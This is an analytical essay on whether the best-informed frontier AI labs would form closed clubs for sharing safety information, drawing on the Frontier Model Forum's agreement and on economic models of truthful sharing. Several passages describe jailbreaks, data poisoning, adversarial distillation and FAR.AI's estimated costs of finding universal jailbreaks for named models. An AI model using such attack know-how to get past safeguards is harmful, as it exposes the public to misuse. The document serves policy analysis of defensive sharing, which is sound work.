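# Would the best-informed AI labs form a closed club for sharing safety information, and would society lose by it?

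## What frontier AI developers share about safety

Frontier AI developers ("labs") are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By building and running these models, each lab learns things about their dangers that nobody outside it knows. Since 2023, several of the largest labs have set up ways to share some of this information with each other. They share voluntarily and choose whom to tell, so a lab with very good information might reasonably prefer partners who can offer equally good information in return. If the labs that know most about safety share only with each other, will that arrangement last, and is it good for everyone, including the other labs and the public?

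### What a lab knows, and why another lab would want it

Safety evidence is what a lab knows about its models' dangers and how well its safeguards work. Some of it comes from tests before release, in which specialists measure, for example, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or can break into a computer network on its own. After release, the lab collects records of attacks, such as the prompts that got past a model's refusals or the accounts a criminal group used, and works out what went wrong in its own incidents.

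Labs hold different amounts of this evidence, for fairly ordinary reasons. The lab with the strongest model tends to find new dangerous capabilities first, because no other lab's model has them yet. Anthropic was in roughly that position in the spring of 2026. Hersman (2026) reports in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the company found the cyber potential of its model Mythos 5 hazardous enough to slow the release. A lab with more users sees more misuse, and a lab with a larger security team recognises more of what it sees. Labs also differ in how much they spend on testing and how willing they are to look for problems.

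Some labs publish more safety information than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists seven OpenAI reports on malicious use of its models between February 2024 and June 2025. For Anthropic it lists one comprehensive report and a page of enforcement statistics, for Google one detailed report, and for Meta none about frontier models. A lab can know a great deal and publish little, so these counts don't show which labs know the most.

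One lab's finding is useful to another mainly because labs build similar models by similar methods. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) will therefore often work on a rival's model with little change. An attacker who loses an account at one lab can also open one at another.

Dangerous abilities tend to appear in several labs' models at about the same time. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives by the director of an industry body for frontier labs, gives some figures on this. In early 2025, researchers used scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, to predict that the best score would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. At the start of 2026, the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80%, and Anthropic later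 reported 93% for Mythos. Meserole uses these figures to argue that the newest models were not a sudden jump. They also suggest that when one lab discovers what its model can do, its closest rivals have fair warning about their own next models.

The same trend makes the warning a little less valuable, because a rival can see the trend for itself. But the rival can't learn from the trend which attack succeeded, which safeguard stopped it, or what the lab tried first that failed. Some evidence is useful mainly to the company it comes from, such as a fault in that company's login system.

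### The Frontier Model Forum

The best-known channel for sharing safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole directs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023. In their founding announcement, the four companies said the Forum would, among other tasks, "establish trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks among companies, governments and others (Anthropic, 2023). They said it would follow responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where the person who finds a flaw typically tells those who can fix it before making it public. The Forum now has six members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit funded by their fees and overseen by a board of their representatives.

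A formal agreement to share took another twenty months. In the meantime, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. It also spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the firms could exchange and what legal protection they would need. All the members then signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum made public in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information.

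Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit to defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. The obvious example is a jailbreak. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupt examples to a model's training data and the model develops a fault.

The second category, threats, covers people who try to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the methods they use. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about adversarial distillation. In this practice, a competitor breaks a lab's terms of service by collecting a strong model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. Pooling information would help because someone who spreads the queries over three labs may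 look unremarkable to each of them.

Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement's examples are abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. A lab might report that its new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them without help. This is probably the most sensitive of the three categories, because a lab that tells its rivals what an unreleased model can do also tells them about its next product.

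Confidentiality also matters because much safety evidence would help an attacker as much as a defender. For example, a developer could use a collection of working jailbreaks to test a model, and an attacker could use the same collection to misuse it. The Forum therefore keeps a private channel in addition to publishing papers on its website. In the agreement's first phase, only member firms could use this channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses of shared information, which firms may apply only to safety and security work.

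The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes three tiers for the results of biological tests: findings for the public, findings for trusted networks of experts, and findings that should stay private. So even in the members' own view, good practice does not mean sharing every finding with everyone.

The Frontier Model Forum gave its first account of the agreement's results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It also said that the legal and technical infrastructure they used protected intellectual property and complied with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude.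 The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare material on dual-use prompts, which are requests that a scientist and a criminal might both make, including guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them.

The mention of jailbreak repositories is the most informative part of this, because it suggests that at least some members shared actual attacks, which are more useful to a safety team than summaries.

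### What outsiders cannot check

It is hard to say how much information is shared under the agreement. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote of it that "details on implementation and use are unclear". The Forum's annual report, published that December, repeated the three categories but gave no figures. The February update named kinds of material but also gave no quantities.

The quality of what labs share is just as hard to judge. One lab might share an old jailbreak that every other lab blocked months ago, while another shares a new one that works on all six companies' models, and both would count as sharing a vulnerability. Outsiders also can't tell who contributes. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that all the Forum's members are party to the agreement, but a member could receive everything and send nothing. One or two labs could be supplying nearly all the useful evidence.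 The Forum has said that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it hasn't described any.

Some of this reticence has an innocent explanation. A detailed list of flaws would show attackers where to look, and firms would stop reporting if they expected their own flaws to be made public. This seems a good reason to withhold the flaws themselves but a much weaker reason to withhold totals by category and year. Totals would be a crude measure, however. Meserole urged Congress to favour signal over volume, and a count would reward members for padding their contributions.

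The clearest outside account of the channel in use is the Bloomberg report on distillation. Distillation threatens the members' business, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate against it whatever they thought about safety. Meserole also argued, reasonably, that distillation is a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Still, labs that readily share information about a common adversary may be much slower to share information that embarrasses them.

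### Signals, groups and three separate questions

Economists who study this kind of sharing model it as a guessing problem. Suppose four fruit growers in a valley each have to guess tonight's lowest temperature to decide whether to light heaters against the frost. Each has a thermometer, and its reading is a *signal*, meaning a private observation, with some error, of a fact that all four care about.

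Two of the growers own good thermometers, with a typical error of half a degree. The other two own old ones, with a typical error of a full degree. *Precision* measures how accurate a signal is, and equals one divided by the variance of its error (the average squared error). A good thermometer has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4, and an old one has a precision of 1/1 = 1. If the errors are independent and growers pool their readings, weighting each by its precision, the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the individual precisions.

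Now suppose that each grower has time to telephone only one neighbour before dark. The valley splits into pairs. A division of everybody into separate groups is a *partition*, and the growers can pair up in two sorts of way:

| Partition | Precision of each pair | Typical error | Total of the four squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good with good, old with old | 8 and 2 | 0.35° and 0.71° | 1.25 |
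| Each good one with an old one | 5 and 5 | 0.45° for everyone | 0.80 |

The first is an *assortative* partition, because it sorts the growers by precision. The second is a *mixed* one.

A partition is *stable* (economists say core-stable) if no set of people could regroup and make some of its members better off and none worse off. The mixed partition is not stable, because the two growers with good thermometers could call each other instead, and both would cut their error from 0.45 to 0.35 of a degree. The assortative partition is stable, because neither of those two would rather call a grower with an old thermometer, and the other two growers have nobody better to call.

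A partition is *efficient* if it gives the highest total of everyone's payoffs. If the damage from a wrong guess grows with the square of the error, the last column of the table measures the total damage, and the mixed partition is the efficient one. So the arrangement that lasts is not always the one that does the most good. The total should also include people who own no thermometer, such as those in a nearby town that goes short of fruit when a crop freezes.

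The example depends on the growers telling each other the truth, and they might not. Two growers who sell in the same market could each profit from the other's ruined crop, so one might lie and report a mild night. Any group that shares information therefore raises three separate questions: whether its members tell the truth, whether the group lasts, and whether the overall outcome is good. A club of labs could be honest and last for years while labs outside it keep releasing models with flaws that the members fixed long ago. A group could also admit every lab and still share nothing useful, because no member dares to report its worst results.

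Nobody has measurements for labs like those for the growers, and the Forum's public record is more useful for some of these questions than for others. There is a little evidence on whether the group holds together. All six members were still party to the agreement more than a year after signing it, though staying in is little burden for a firm that contributes very little. Smaller groups can also form among the six. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks.

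The evidence for honesty is the Forum's statement that members shared what the agreement covers. It is unclear what they chose to leave out, and a lab can mislead its partners by omission. The total outcome is the hardest to judge from published material. The Forum describes benefits to members, and non-members can read its public papers, but outsiders can't tell which flaws in other companies' models would have been fixed sooner with a private warning.

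## The case that the best-informed labs form a stable but wasteful club

The example of the four fruit growers allowed each of them only one telephone call, so they had to form pairs, and it assumed they were honest. Labs can have as many partners as they are willing to take on, and they can lie. Pin (2026), in *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs*, analyzes groups of any size whose members can send each other false reports. In this model, the best informed still end up together, and the total benefit can still be lower than if they had spread out among the others.

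Pin, an economist at the University of Siena, offers this as a general theory. His examples are researchers who show early ideas to chosen colleagues, firms in restricted alliances, and professionals who rely on a trusted circle. He doesn't discuss AI labs, and the paper contains proofs rather than data. His conclusions apply to labs only as far as labs fit his assumptions.

### The model

Everyone in the model wants to know the same unknown number, θ, which economists call the state. For labs, θ could be how strong a safeguard has to be to stop people from using a model to make a pathogen. Before looking into it, all the labs have the same rough idea of θ. This shared starting belief is the *prior*, and σ is its precision. (Pin sets the prior's average at zero, so θ is really the distance between the truth and what everybody expected.)

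Events then follow in this order:

1. The labs choose partners. A link between two labs needs the consent of both.
2. Each lab gets a private signal, which equals θ plus a random error. Labs differ in the precision of their signals, τ, and everybody knows everybody else's precision.
3. Each lab sends a private message to each partner about its own signal. It can tell the truth, lie, or tell different partners different things. It can't pass on what other labs have told it.
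4. Each lab chooses an action, a, such as how strong to make its safeguard.
5. The labs receive their payoffs.

A lab with d partners gets

U = −(a − θ)² − γ × [average of (a − a′)² over its partners] − c(d),

where a′ is the partner's action.

The first term is a penalty for being wrong, which grows with the square of the error. A safeguard that is too weak lets attackers through, and one that is too strong turns away legitimate users. The second term, weighted by γ > 0, is a penalty for acting differently from one's partners. Labs might care about this because a lab with much looser safeguards than its partners looks negligent when something goes wrong, while one with much tighter safeguards may lose customers. The last term, c(d), is a penalty for maintaining links, which for labs would include legal work, secure channels and the risk of leaks. It is zero for a lab with no partners, and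 each further partner adds at least as much as the one before.

In this formula, a lab gains nothing from another lab's mistakes. That is a generous assumption about commercial rivals, and Pin's results on honesty depend on it.

### Why members of a clique tell the truth

In a clique, every member has a link to every other member and to nobody outside. If they all report truthfully, they all have the same set of signals and arrive at the same best estimate of θ. As with the growers' readings, each signal counts in proportion to its precision. The members then all take the same action, so the penalty for acting differently is zero. The expected squared error of their estimate is 1/(σ + S), where S is the sum of the members' precisions. In a truthful clique of m labs, each member therefore expects a payoff of

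−1/(σ + S) − c(m − 1).

Suppose one member lies. It still receives true reports from the others, so it still knows the best estimate. If it overstates its own signal, each partner that believes it will take an action that is too high, by the size of the lie times the weight of the liar's signal, τ/(σ + S). The liar can then take the right action and differ from its partners, or move towards them and be wrong about θ. Either way it loses something, and telling the truth would have avoided both losses. Pin's proof covers any combination of lies to several partners, followed by whatever action suits the liar best.

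A lab can lose a significant amount by overstating its signal. If two labs each have a precision of 4, and σ and γ both equal 1, each signal has a weight of 4/9 in the shared estimate. A lab that overstates its signal by 1 therefore moves its partner's action by 0.44. Its best response is to meet its partner halfway, which still leaves it 0.099 worse off. That is more than the 0.089 it gains in accuracy from having this partner.

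This argument works because all the members of a clique know the same things. Pin gives an example where they don't, and where honesty fails. Three agents are linked in a line, with no link between the two ends. All the precisions and γ equal 1. If everybody were truthful, the middle agent would have all three signals, and the most accurate estimate would give each a weight of 1/4. But the middle agent also wants to match its partners, and each partner has seen only two of the three signals. It therefore gives a weight of 0.3 to its own signal, which both partners have seen, and 0.2 to each of the other two.

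The agents at the ends can predict this. Suppose one of them has a signal of 8. Its signal is only as precise as the prior, which was zero, so its best guess is that θ is 4, and it expects the other two signals to be about 4 as well. If it reports 8, it expects the middle agent's action to be 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.6, which is too low. If it reports 10, it expects exactly 4, so its best report is 5/4 of its true signal. (Pin's text of May 2026 has 9/8 because he holds the end agent's own action fixed. If that agent can adjust its action too, the answer is 5/4.) The middle agent can't correct for this by scaling the report down, because the end agent would then exaggerate more. The end agents therefore misreport their signals even though all three agents want the right answer and none of them wants to harm the others.

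A lab that has separate agreements with two labs that don't share with each other would be in the middle of such a line. If the three signed one agreement and every report went to all of them, they would form a clique. That is a legitimate reason for sharing in closed groups, unrelated to secrecy or market power.

Pin proves that truthful communication is possible in any network that consists entirely of separate cliques. At least one other network, the line, can't support it. These results don't establish that truthful communication is possible only in separate cliques, because there are many other networks and combinations of precisions that neither the proof nor the example covers.

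Even where honest sharing is possible, it is not certain. Pin's first proposition is that every network has an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. Game theorists call this *babbling*. Every agent sends the same message whatever its signal, and every agent ignores what it receives. No agent gains by changing its behavior alone, because the others would ignore an honest message and their own messages contain no information. Labs could therefore all stay in a sharing agreement, with a secure channel, and still exchange nothing useful.

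### How the clubs fill up

Pin uses the notion of stability from the growers' example to determine which cliques form. Agents who regroup can change how they communicate as well as their links. This rules out babbling, because the members of a babbling clique could agree to start telling the truth and would all gain. Real companies may find that switch harder than Pin's agents do.

All members of a truthful clique get the same payoff. Among cliques of a given size, they all prefer the one with the highest total precision. So members never disagree about whom to invite, because they all want the best-informed partner available.

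Pin finds the stable arrangement by starting with the most precise agent and adding the next most precise for as long as the gain in accuracy to each member exceeds the cost of one more link. Each newcomer costs at least as much as the one before but improves the estimate by less, partly because its signal is less precise and partly because the club already knows more. Once one more member isn't worth the cost, nobody further down the list will be either, and the club closes. The best-informed agents still outside then start a second club in the same way.

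Pin gives an example with four agents in symbols, and it is easier to follow with numbers, which are not his. Let σ = 1. Two well-informed labs have a precision of 4 and two less-informed labs have a precision of 1, like the growers' good and old thermometers. Each link costs each of its two labs 0.05. The unit here is squared error. A well-informed lab on its own has an expected squared error of 0.2, so a link costs it a quarter of that. The first club could take any of four sizes:

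| Members of the first club (by precision) | Expected squared error | Link costs per member | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 4, 4 | 0.111 | 0.05 | −0.161 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 0.100 | 0.10 | −0.200 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 0.091 | 0.15 | −0.241 |

The club closes at two members. A third would reduce each member's expected squared error by only 0.011, which is less than the 0.05 deducted from each member's payoff for admitting it. The two less-informed labs would each get −0.5 alone and −0.383 as a pair, so they form the second club.

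Why couldn't some cleverer arrangement tempt one of the well-informed labs away? Pin answers this by asking how well any lab could possibly do. A lab with d partners can base its action on at most d + 1 signals, namely its own and theirs. At the very best, these are the d + 1 most precise signals that exist, everyone reports them truthfully, and all the partners act alike. The lab's payoff therefore can't be higher than

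−1/(σ + the sum of the d + 1 highest precisions) − c(d).

The procedure sets the size of the first club to maximize this expression. The club's members have the best payoff any lab could get under any arrangement (−0.161 in the example), so they can't gain by leaving. If the labs start from an arrangement without this club, its would-be members can leave that arrangement and form it.

Pin then sets the first club aside and repeats the argument for the agents who remain. They might do much better with a partner from the first club, but a link needs the consent of both sides, and the first club's members have no reason to give it. Repeating this step for each club shows that the sorted partition is the only stable outcome, apart from swaps between equally precise agents and exact ties over the size of a club. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (Gallo and Klaus,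 2024) describes a similar argument by Banerjee and colleagues (2001), who built up the only stable partition step by step in settings where agents can always find a group that all its members rank first.

The model lets any set of agents, however large, leave together. Pin acknowledges that if only single agents or pairs could deviate, more arrangements would count as stable, possibly including more efficient ones. This matters little in the four-lab example, where two labs are enough to break up the mixed pairs, just as two growers were. At a cost of 0.05, even one lab is enough. A well-informed lab gets −0.217 in a mixed pair and −0.200 alone, so it would rather share with nobody than with a less-informed lab.

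### Where the waste comes from

Pin's total covers only the agents in the model. The public isn't among them, so the total includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that the labs' own losses reflect it.

The waste comes from diminishing returns. One more unit of precision lowers the expected squared error of a club with a total precision of 8 from 1/9 to 1/10, a gain of 0.011 for each member. In a club with a total precision of 2, it lowers the error from 1/3 to 1/4, a gain of 0.083. The stable arrangement therefore wastes good evidence by putting it in a club that already has plenty, where it reduces error less than it would in a poorly informed club.

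These are the payoffs in the four-lab example, at two different link costs:

| Cost per link | Arrangement | Each well-informed lab | Each less-informed lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Sorted pairs (stable) | −0.161 | −0.383 | −1.089 |
| 0.05 | Mixed pairs | −0.217 | −0.217 | −0.867 |
| 0.05 | All four together | −0.241 | −0.241 | −0.964 |
| 0.02 | Sorted pairs (stable) | −0.131 | −0.353 | −0.969 |
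| 0.02 | Mixed pairs | −0.187 | −0.187 | −0.747 |
| 0.02 | All four together | −0.151 | −0.151 | −0.604 |

At a link cost of 0.05, mixed pairs give the highest total of any way to divide the four labs into clubs. If the well-informed labs leave their mixed pairs to pair with each other, each of them gains 0.056 and each lab they leave behind loses 0.167, three times as much. Link costs don't affect this comparison because every lab has one partner in both arrangements.

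The direction of this result doesn't depend on the numbers. If h is the precision of the well-informed agents and ℓ that of the others, Pin shows that

½ × [1/(σ + 2h) + 1/(σ + 2ℓ)] > 1/(σ + h + ℓ)

whenever h is greater than ℓ. The left side is the average squared error in sorted pairs and the right side is the squared error in mixed pairs. The inequality holds because 1/(σ + S) falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a gain at the low end outweighs an equal loss of precision at the high end.

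At a cost of 0.02 per link, the top club still closes after two members, because a third would bring only 0.011. But the cost is now low enough that one club of all four labs would be the best arrangement. Compared with sorted pairs, it would make each less-informed lab 0.202 better off, but the well-informed labs keep the others out to avoid losing 0.020 each, about a tenth as much.

The problem here is more the club's small size than how labs are sorted into clubs. A newcomer gains access to everything the members know, but when the members decide whether to admit it, they consider only what it can tell them. Pin notes that stable clubs may therefore be too small, even apart from sorting.

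Would cheaper links solve the problem? In the example they do, but only if they become very cheap:

| Cost per link | Clubs that form (by precision) | Arrangement with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.009 | All four together | All four together |
| 0.009 to 0.011 | 4, 4, 1; and 1 alone | All four together |
| 0.011 to 0.038 | 4, 4; and 1, 1 | All four together |
| 0.038 to 0.089 | 4, 4; and 1, 1 | Mixed pairs |
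| 0.089 to 0.167 | 4 alone; 4 alone; and 1, 1 | Mixed pairs |
| 0.167 to 0.183 | Nobody shares | Mixed pairs |
| Above 0.183 | Nobody shares | Nobody shares |

When the cost of sharing is between 0.009 and 0.183, the labs never end up in the best arrangement. Within that range, a measure that lowers the cost can leave the least-informed lab worse off, even though the total payoff rises. When the cost falls from 0.02 to 0.01, for example, the top club admits one of the two less-informed labs. The other loses its only partner, and its payoff drops from −0.353 to −0.5.

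The size of the waste depends heavily on σ, which measures how much everybody knows before anyone shares. The gap between sorted and mixed pairs is 0.222 at σ = 1. It would be only 0.002 at σ = 20, assuming links took little enough effort for the pairs to form at all. If this carries over to labs, a closed club matters most for new hazards, on which little has been published, and hardly at all for well-known ones.

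It would be a mistake to see the waste as the price of honesty. Pin writes of one assortative force that supports truthful communication and stability and can also produce inefficient segregation. But his proof of truthfulness applies to every partition into cliques, sorted or not. A mixed pair is a clique too, and its members have the same reason to tell each other the truth. Sorting is necessary for stability but contributes nothing to honesty. So in this model there is an arrangement that is both honest and better in total, and the only thing wrong with it is that the well-informed labs would leave. (They would leave, at any rate, as long as the others can't pay them to stay, and Pin's notion of stability excludes such payments.)

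### Sorting in other models

Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013) had already found something close to Pin's point about efficiency. They studied decision makers who each hold some private information and can send each other true or false messages. They showed that welfare depends on both the number of truthful messages and how evenly those messages are distributed across the decision makers.

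Meng (2021), in *Learning from like-minded people*, also found that people sort into groups wastefully, but for a different reason. In Meng's model, people start with different beliefs about the unknown state. They choose whom to talk to, receive private signals of equal quality, exchange messages and act. Like-minded people tell each other more of the truth, but people gain more from influencing someone who thinks differently, because a like-minded person would have acted in much the same way without persuasion. When signals and actions can each take only two values, people group with those who think alike, and this lowers social welfare.

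The finding is narrower than Pin's in one respect, since Meng, describing an earlier version of the paper, reports counterexamples with more than two signals or actions. It also concerns differences in opinion rather than knowledge, because everyone in the model is equally well informed. Labs differ in both opinion and knowledge, so several labs with similar views on how dangerous their models are might form a closed group for Meng's reason, and outsiders could be unable to tell it from a club of the best informed.

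The two may be hard to tell apart from inside too. Pin assumes that everybody knows how precise everybody else's signal is. In *Mutual Admiration Clubs*, a draft from 2008, Suen drops the assumption that people can recognise good information. In his model, some people receive real signals, and others receive pure noise that they take for information. Each person tries to join the group that seems to have the most to teach, so people split into like-minded groups, each convinced that it is the better informed. Labs can at least check some claims directly, for instance by trying a jailbreak that a partner reports, but they can't so easily check a partner's judgement about a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

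*Revealing information* (Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo, 2026) is a better guide to what happens among rivals. In its model, at most one of several traders learns what an asset will be worth, and some are more likely than others to be the one who does. Before anyone learns anything, the traders form links by mutual consent. In the only equilibrium, they form separate cliques, ranked by how likely their members are to learn the value. Everyone wants partners who are likely to learn it, while a trader with news to share cares only about how many partners will receive it. The traders pay nothing for links, but competition limits the size of a clique because every partner who hears the news can trade on it too. The test of stability is also milder than Pin's, since it considers only departures by single traders and pairs.

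Sorting therefore appears among competitors as well, and under a weaker notion of stability, but the waste does not. Allmis and colleagues point out that trade in their model is zero-sum. When a trader shares news, the price falls, and the buyers gain what the asset's original owners lose. The total is the same whichever cliques form, and exclusive clubs only change who gets the money. The prediction that well-informed labs will seek each other out therefore seems more robust than the prediction that society loses by it. The second prediction needs a further premise, that a lab which makes better safety decisions creates a gain rather than taking one from somebody else. That premise is very plausible for decisions that prevent accidents and misuse.

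Sorting isn't universal either. Gallo and Klaus study groups that divide money among their members. In their opening example, three researchers claim 2, 6 and 22 units of funding. Any group of two or more gets about half of what its members claim, and the members split it equally, except that nobody can receive more than they claimed. The researcher who claims 22 does best by pairing with the one who claims 2, and that pairing is stable. Their group gets 12, the partner takes 2, and 10 is left. With the researcher who claims 6, the group would get 14, the partner would take 6, and only 8 would be left.

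Unlike money, the shared estimate in Pin's clubs isn't used up when one member uses it, so everyone wants the best-informed partners. Evidence about a jailbreak is similar if a lab that blocks the attack is no worse off when its partner blocks it too.

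## The case that a closed club can be the right arrangement

The waste in the four-lab example depends on four simplifying assumptions: every link takes the same resources whoever is at the other end, an error does the same damage at every lab, a finding is equally useful to everyone who hears it, and the labs' errors are independent. None of these is quite true of real labs, and a defense of a closed club can start from any of them. Pin doesn't work through the cases where the assumptions fail, so the arithmetic for those cases here is not his.

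### Evidence that is dangerous to share

Some safety evidence, such as a file of working jailbreaks, would also help attackers. Researchers use the term *information hazard* for the harm that true information can do by spreading. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) adds attention hazards, where a report that AI could help with some biological threat may give people the idea. The Forum advises telling only those who can act on a model's specific weakness until someone has fixed it or a set time, such as twelve months, has passed. Until then, it advises against sharing the weakness even with trusted networks of experts, including other developers. The Forum's members seem to be less strict in practice, since they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (though perhaps not biological ones).

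Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar approach in December 2026. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) announced that researchers at the two labs had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The labs will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

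Each additional holder of a secret makes a leak more likely. If every holder has an independent 2% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 4% with two holders, 11% with six and 55% with forty. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about forty companies so they could improve their security before a wider release. The outsiders had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told the magazine that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. The case is an imperfect guide to safety evidence, because a model that thousands of people use is harder to protect than a report that a few engineers read, and because the outsiders apparently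 came in through one of Anthropic's vendors.

Since the link cost includes the risk of leaks, one can read it as the expected harm from each copy of a lab's evidence that another lab holds. Two pairs create four such copies, and one club of all four labs creates twelve. Compared with sorted pairs, the inclusive club lowers the total squared error by 0.525 but creates eight more copies. The sorted pairs are therefore better than the inclusive club if the expected harm per copy exceeds about 0.066.

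A lab probably won't count all of this harm, because a leaked recipe would mostly harm the public. Suppose each lab spends only 0.005 of its own money and effort on a link. The four labs will then form a single club. But if each copy also does the public an expected harm of more than 0.061, even the sorted pairs would have been better. Leaks can therefore make voluntary clubs too large, which is the opposite of Pin's worry.

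However, this argument supports small clubs, which don't have to be sorted. Mixed pairs create as many copies as sorted pairs do, and their total error is lower by 0.222 at any link cost. The argument justifies sorting only if less-informed labs are also worse at keeping secrets. That is plausible, since a lab with a small security team might both know less and leak more. In the example, each mixed pair would have to bring an additional expected harm of 0.111, which is slightly more than the two labs' combined link cost when it is 0.05 for each.

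Secrecy also harms labs outside the club, which can't fix a flaw they don't know about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Until an outside lab learns of the flaw, its users are safe only if attackers don't find it. Finding a flaw sometimes takes little effort. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that Gleave heads, describes its attacks on four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Some of the successful jailbreaks consisted of parts that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

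The cryptography case also suggests that a warning can be shared more widely than the method behind it. Anyone can start moving to the newer cryptographic standards without knowing how the attack on the old ones works. This won't work for every finding, because a lab that has to block a jailbreak usually needs to see it, or at least know its type. The two labs made their discoveries separately, so a third lab of similar ability may soon do the same, and if so, withholding the method from it would gain little time.

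### Mistakes that do more harm at the leading labs

Pin adds up the payoffs as if an error mattered equally wherever it occurred. But the labs that know most about safety may also have the strongest models, and when a safeguard fails on the strongest model, an attacker may get help that no other tool offers. Anthropic reasons similarly about its model Claude Fable 5. It tries to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many models can already find.

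How much more would a leading lab's error have to count? Let w be the weight on a well-informed lab's squared error, with a weight of 1 for the others. A move from mixed to sorted pairs costs each less-informed lab three times what each well-informed lab gains, so sorted pairs are better once w is above 3. In general, the condition is

w > (σ + 2h)/(σ + 2ℓ),

where h and ℓ are again the precisions of the well-informed and less-informed labs. The right side compares everything the top pair knows, including the prior, with everything the bottom pair knows. So the wider the gap in knowledge, the higher the weight has to be. If the well-informed labs had a precision of 40 instead of 4, w would have to be above 27. This defence of the club is weakest where the leaders know far more than everyone else, because that is where the others have most to gain from them.

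A sorted partition also has to beat clubs of other sizes. These are the weighted totals for the main contenders at a link cost of 0.085:

| Arrangement (by precision) | Total with w = 1 | Total with w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted pairs: 4, 4; and 1, 1 | −1.229 | −1.896 |
| Mixed pairs: 4, 1; and 4, 1 | −1.007 | −2.007 |
| 4, 4, 1; and 1 alone | −1.310 | −1.910 |
| All four together | −1.384 | −1.929 |

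With w = 4, the sorted pairs give the highest total of any partition, and the labs would also form these pairs on their own. So a closed club of the best-informed labs can be both stable and efficient.

This is a fairly special case, though. With w = 4, sorted pairs are the best arrangement only at link costs between 0.081 and 0.167. Below that, one club of all four is better. If the additional harm falls on the public, the labs ignore it and form sorted pairs only at link costs between 0.011 and 0.089, which barely overlaps the range where sorted pairs are best. The case for a closed club is stronger if the leading labs bear the additional harm themselves, for example through lawsuits and lost customers. They then have more reason to share, and they form sorted pairs at any link cost between 0.044 and 0.167, which includes the whole range where sorted pairs are best.

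*Matching information* (Chade and Eeckhout, 2018) studies how to divide experts among teams and derives a stricter test. In one example, four experts with precisions of 20, 20, 5 and 5 can split their time between two firms, one of which does more important work. Complete sorting is best only if the more important firm counts at least 16 times as much as the other. The same calculation for the four labs gives a threshold of 9 instead of 3, because complete sorting now has to beat partial mixtures as well. With w = 4, the ideal division of the labs' total precision of 10 would be 7 and 3, whereas sorted pairs have 8 and 2. Labs could approximate such a division by lending specialists to each other for part of the year.

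The leaders may not even deserve the higher weight. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost over $14,000. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. An attacker can try another model when one refuses, so for any harm that all four models could assist, further improving the best-defended model may prevent very little.

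These figures measure safeguards rather than knowledge, and a lab may know about a weakness without fixing it. But they suggest that w varies. It could be far above 3 for an ability that only the strongest model has, and below 1 for one that several models share. A closed club could therefore be right for one finding and wrong for another, even with the same members.

### Findings that are useful only to similar labs

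The labs in Pin's model all want to know the same number, but real labs may have different questions. How to supervise a model working alone for days is of little use to a lab whose model can't do that. The Frontier Model Forum makes a practical version of this argument. It calls the scope of its sharing agreement "deliberately narrow" and explains that it started with its own members because they are most directly engaged in building technical solutions to the risks. It also warns that a vague mandate can burden participants with "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context, priority or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions.

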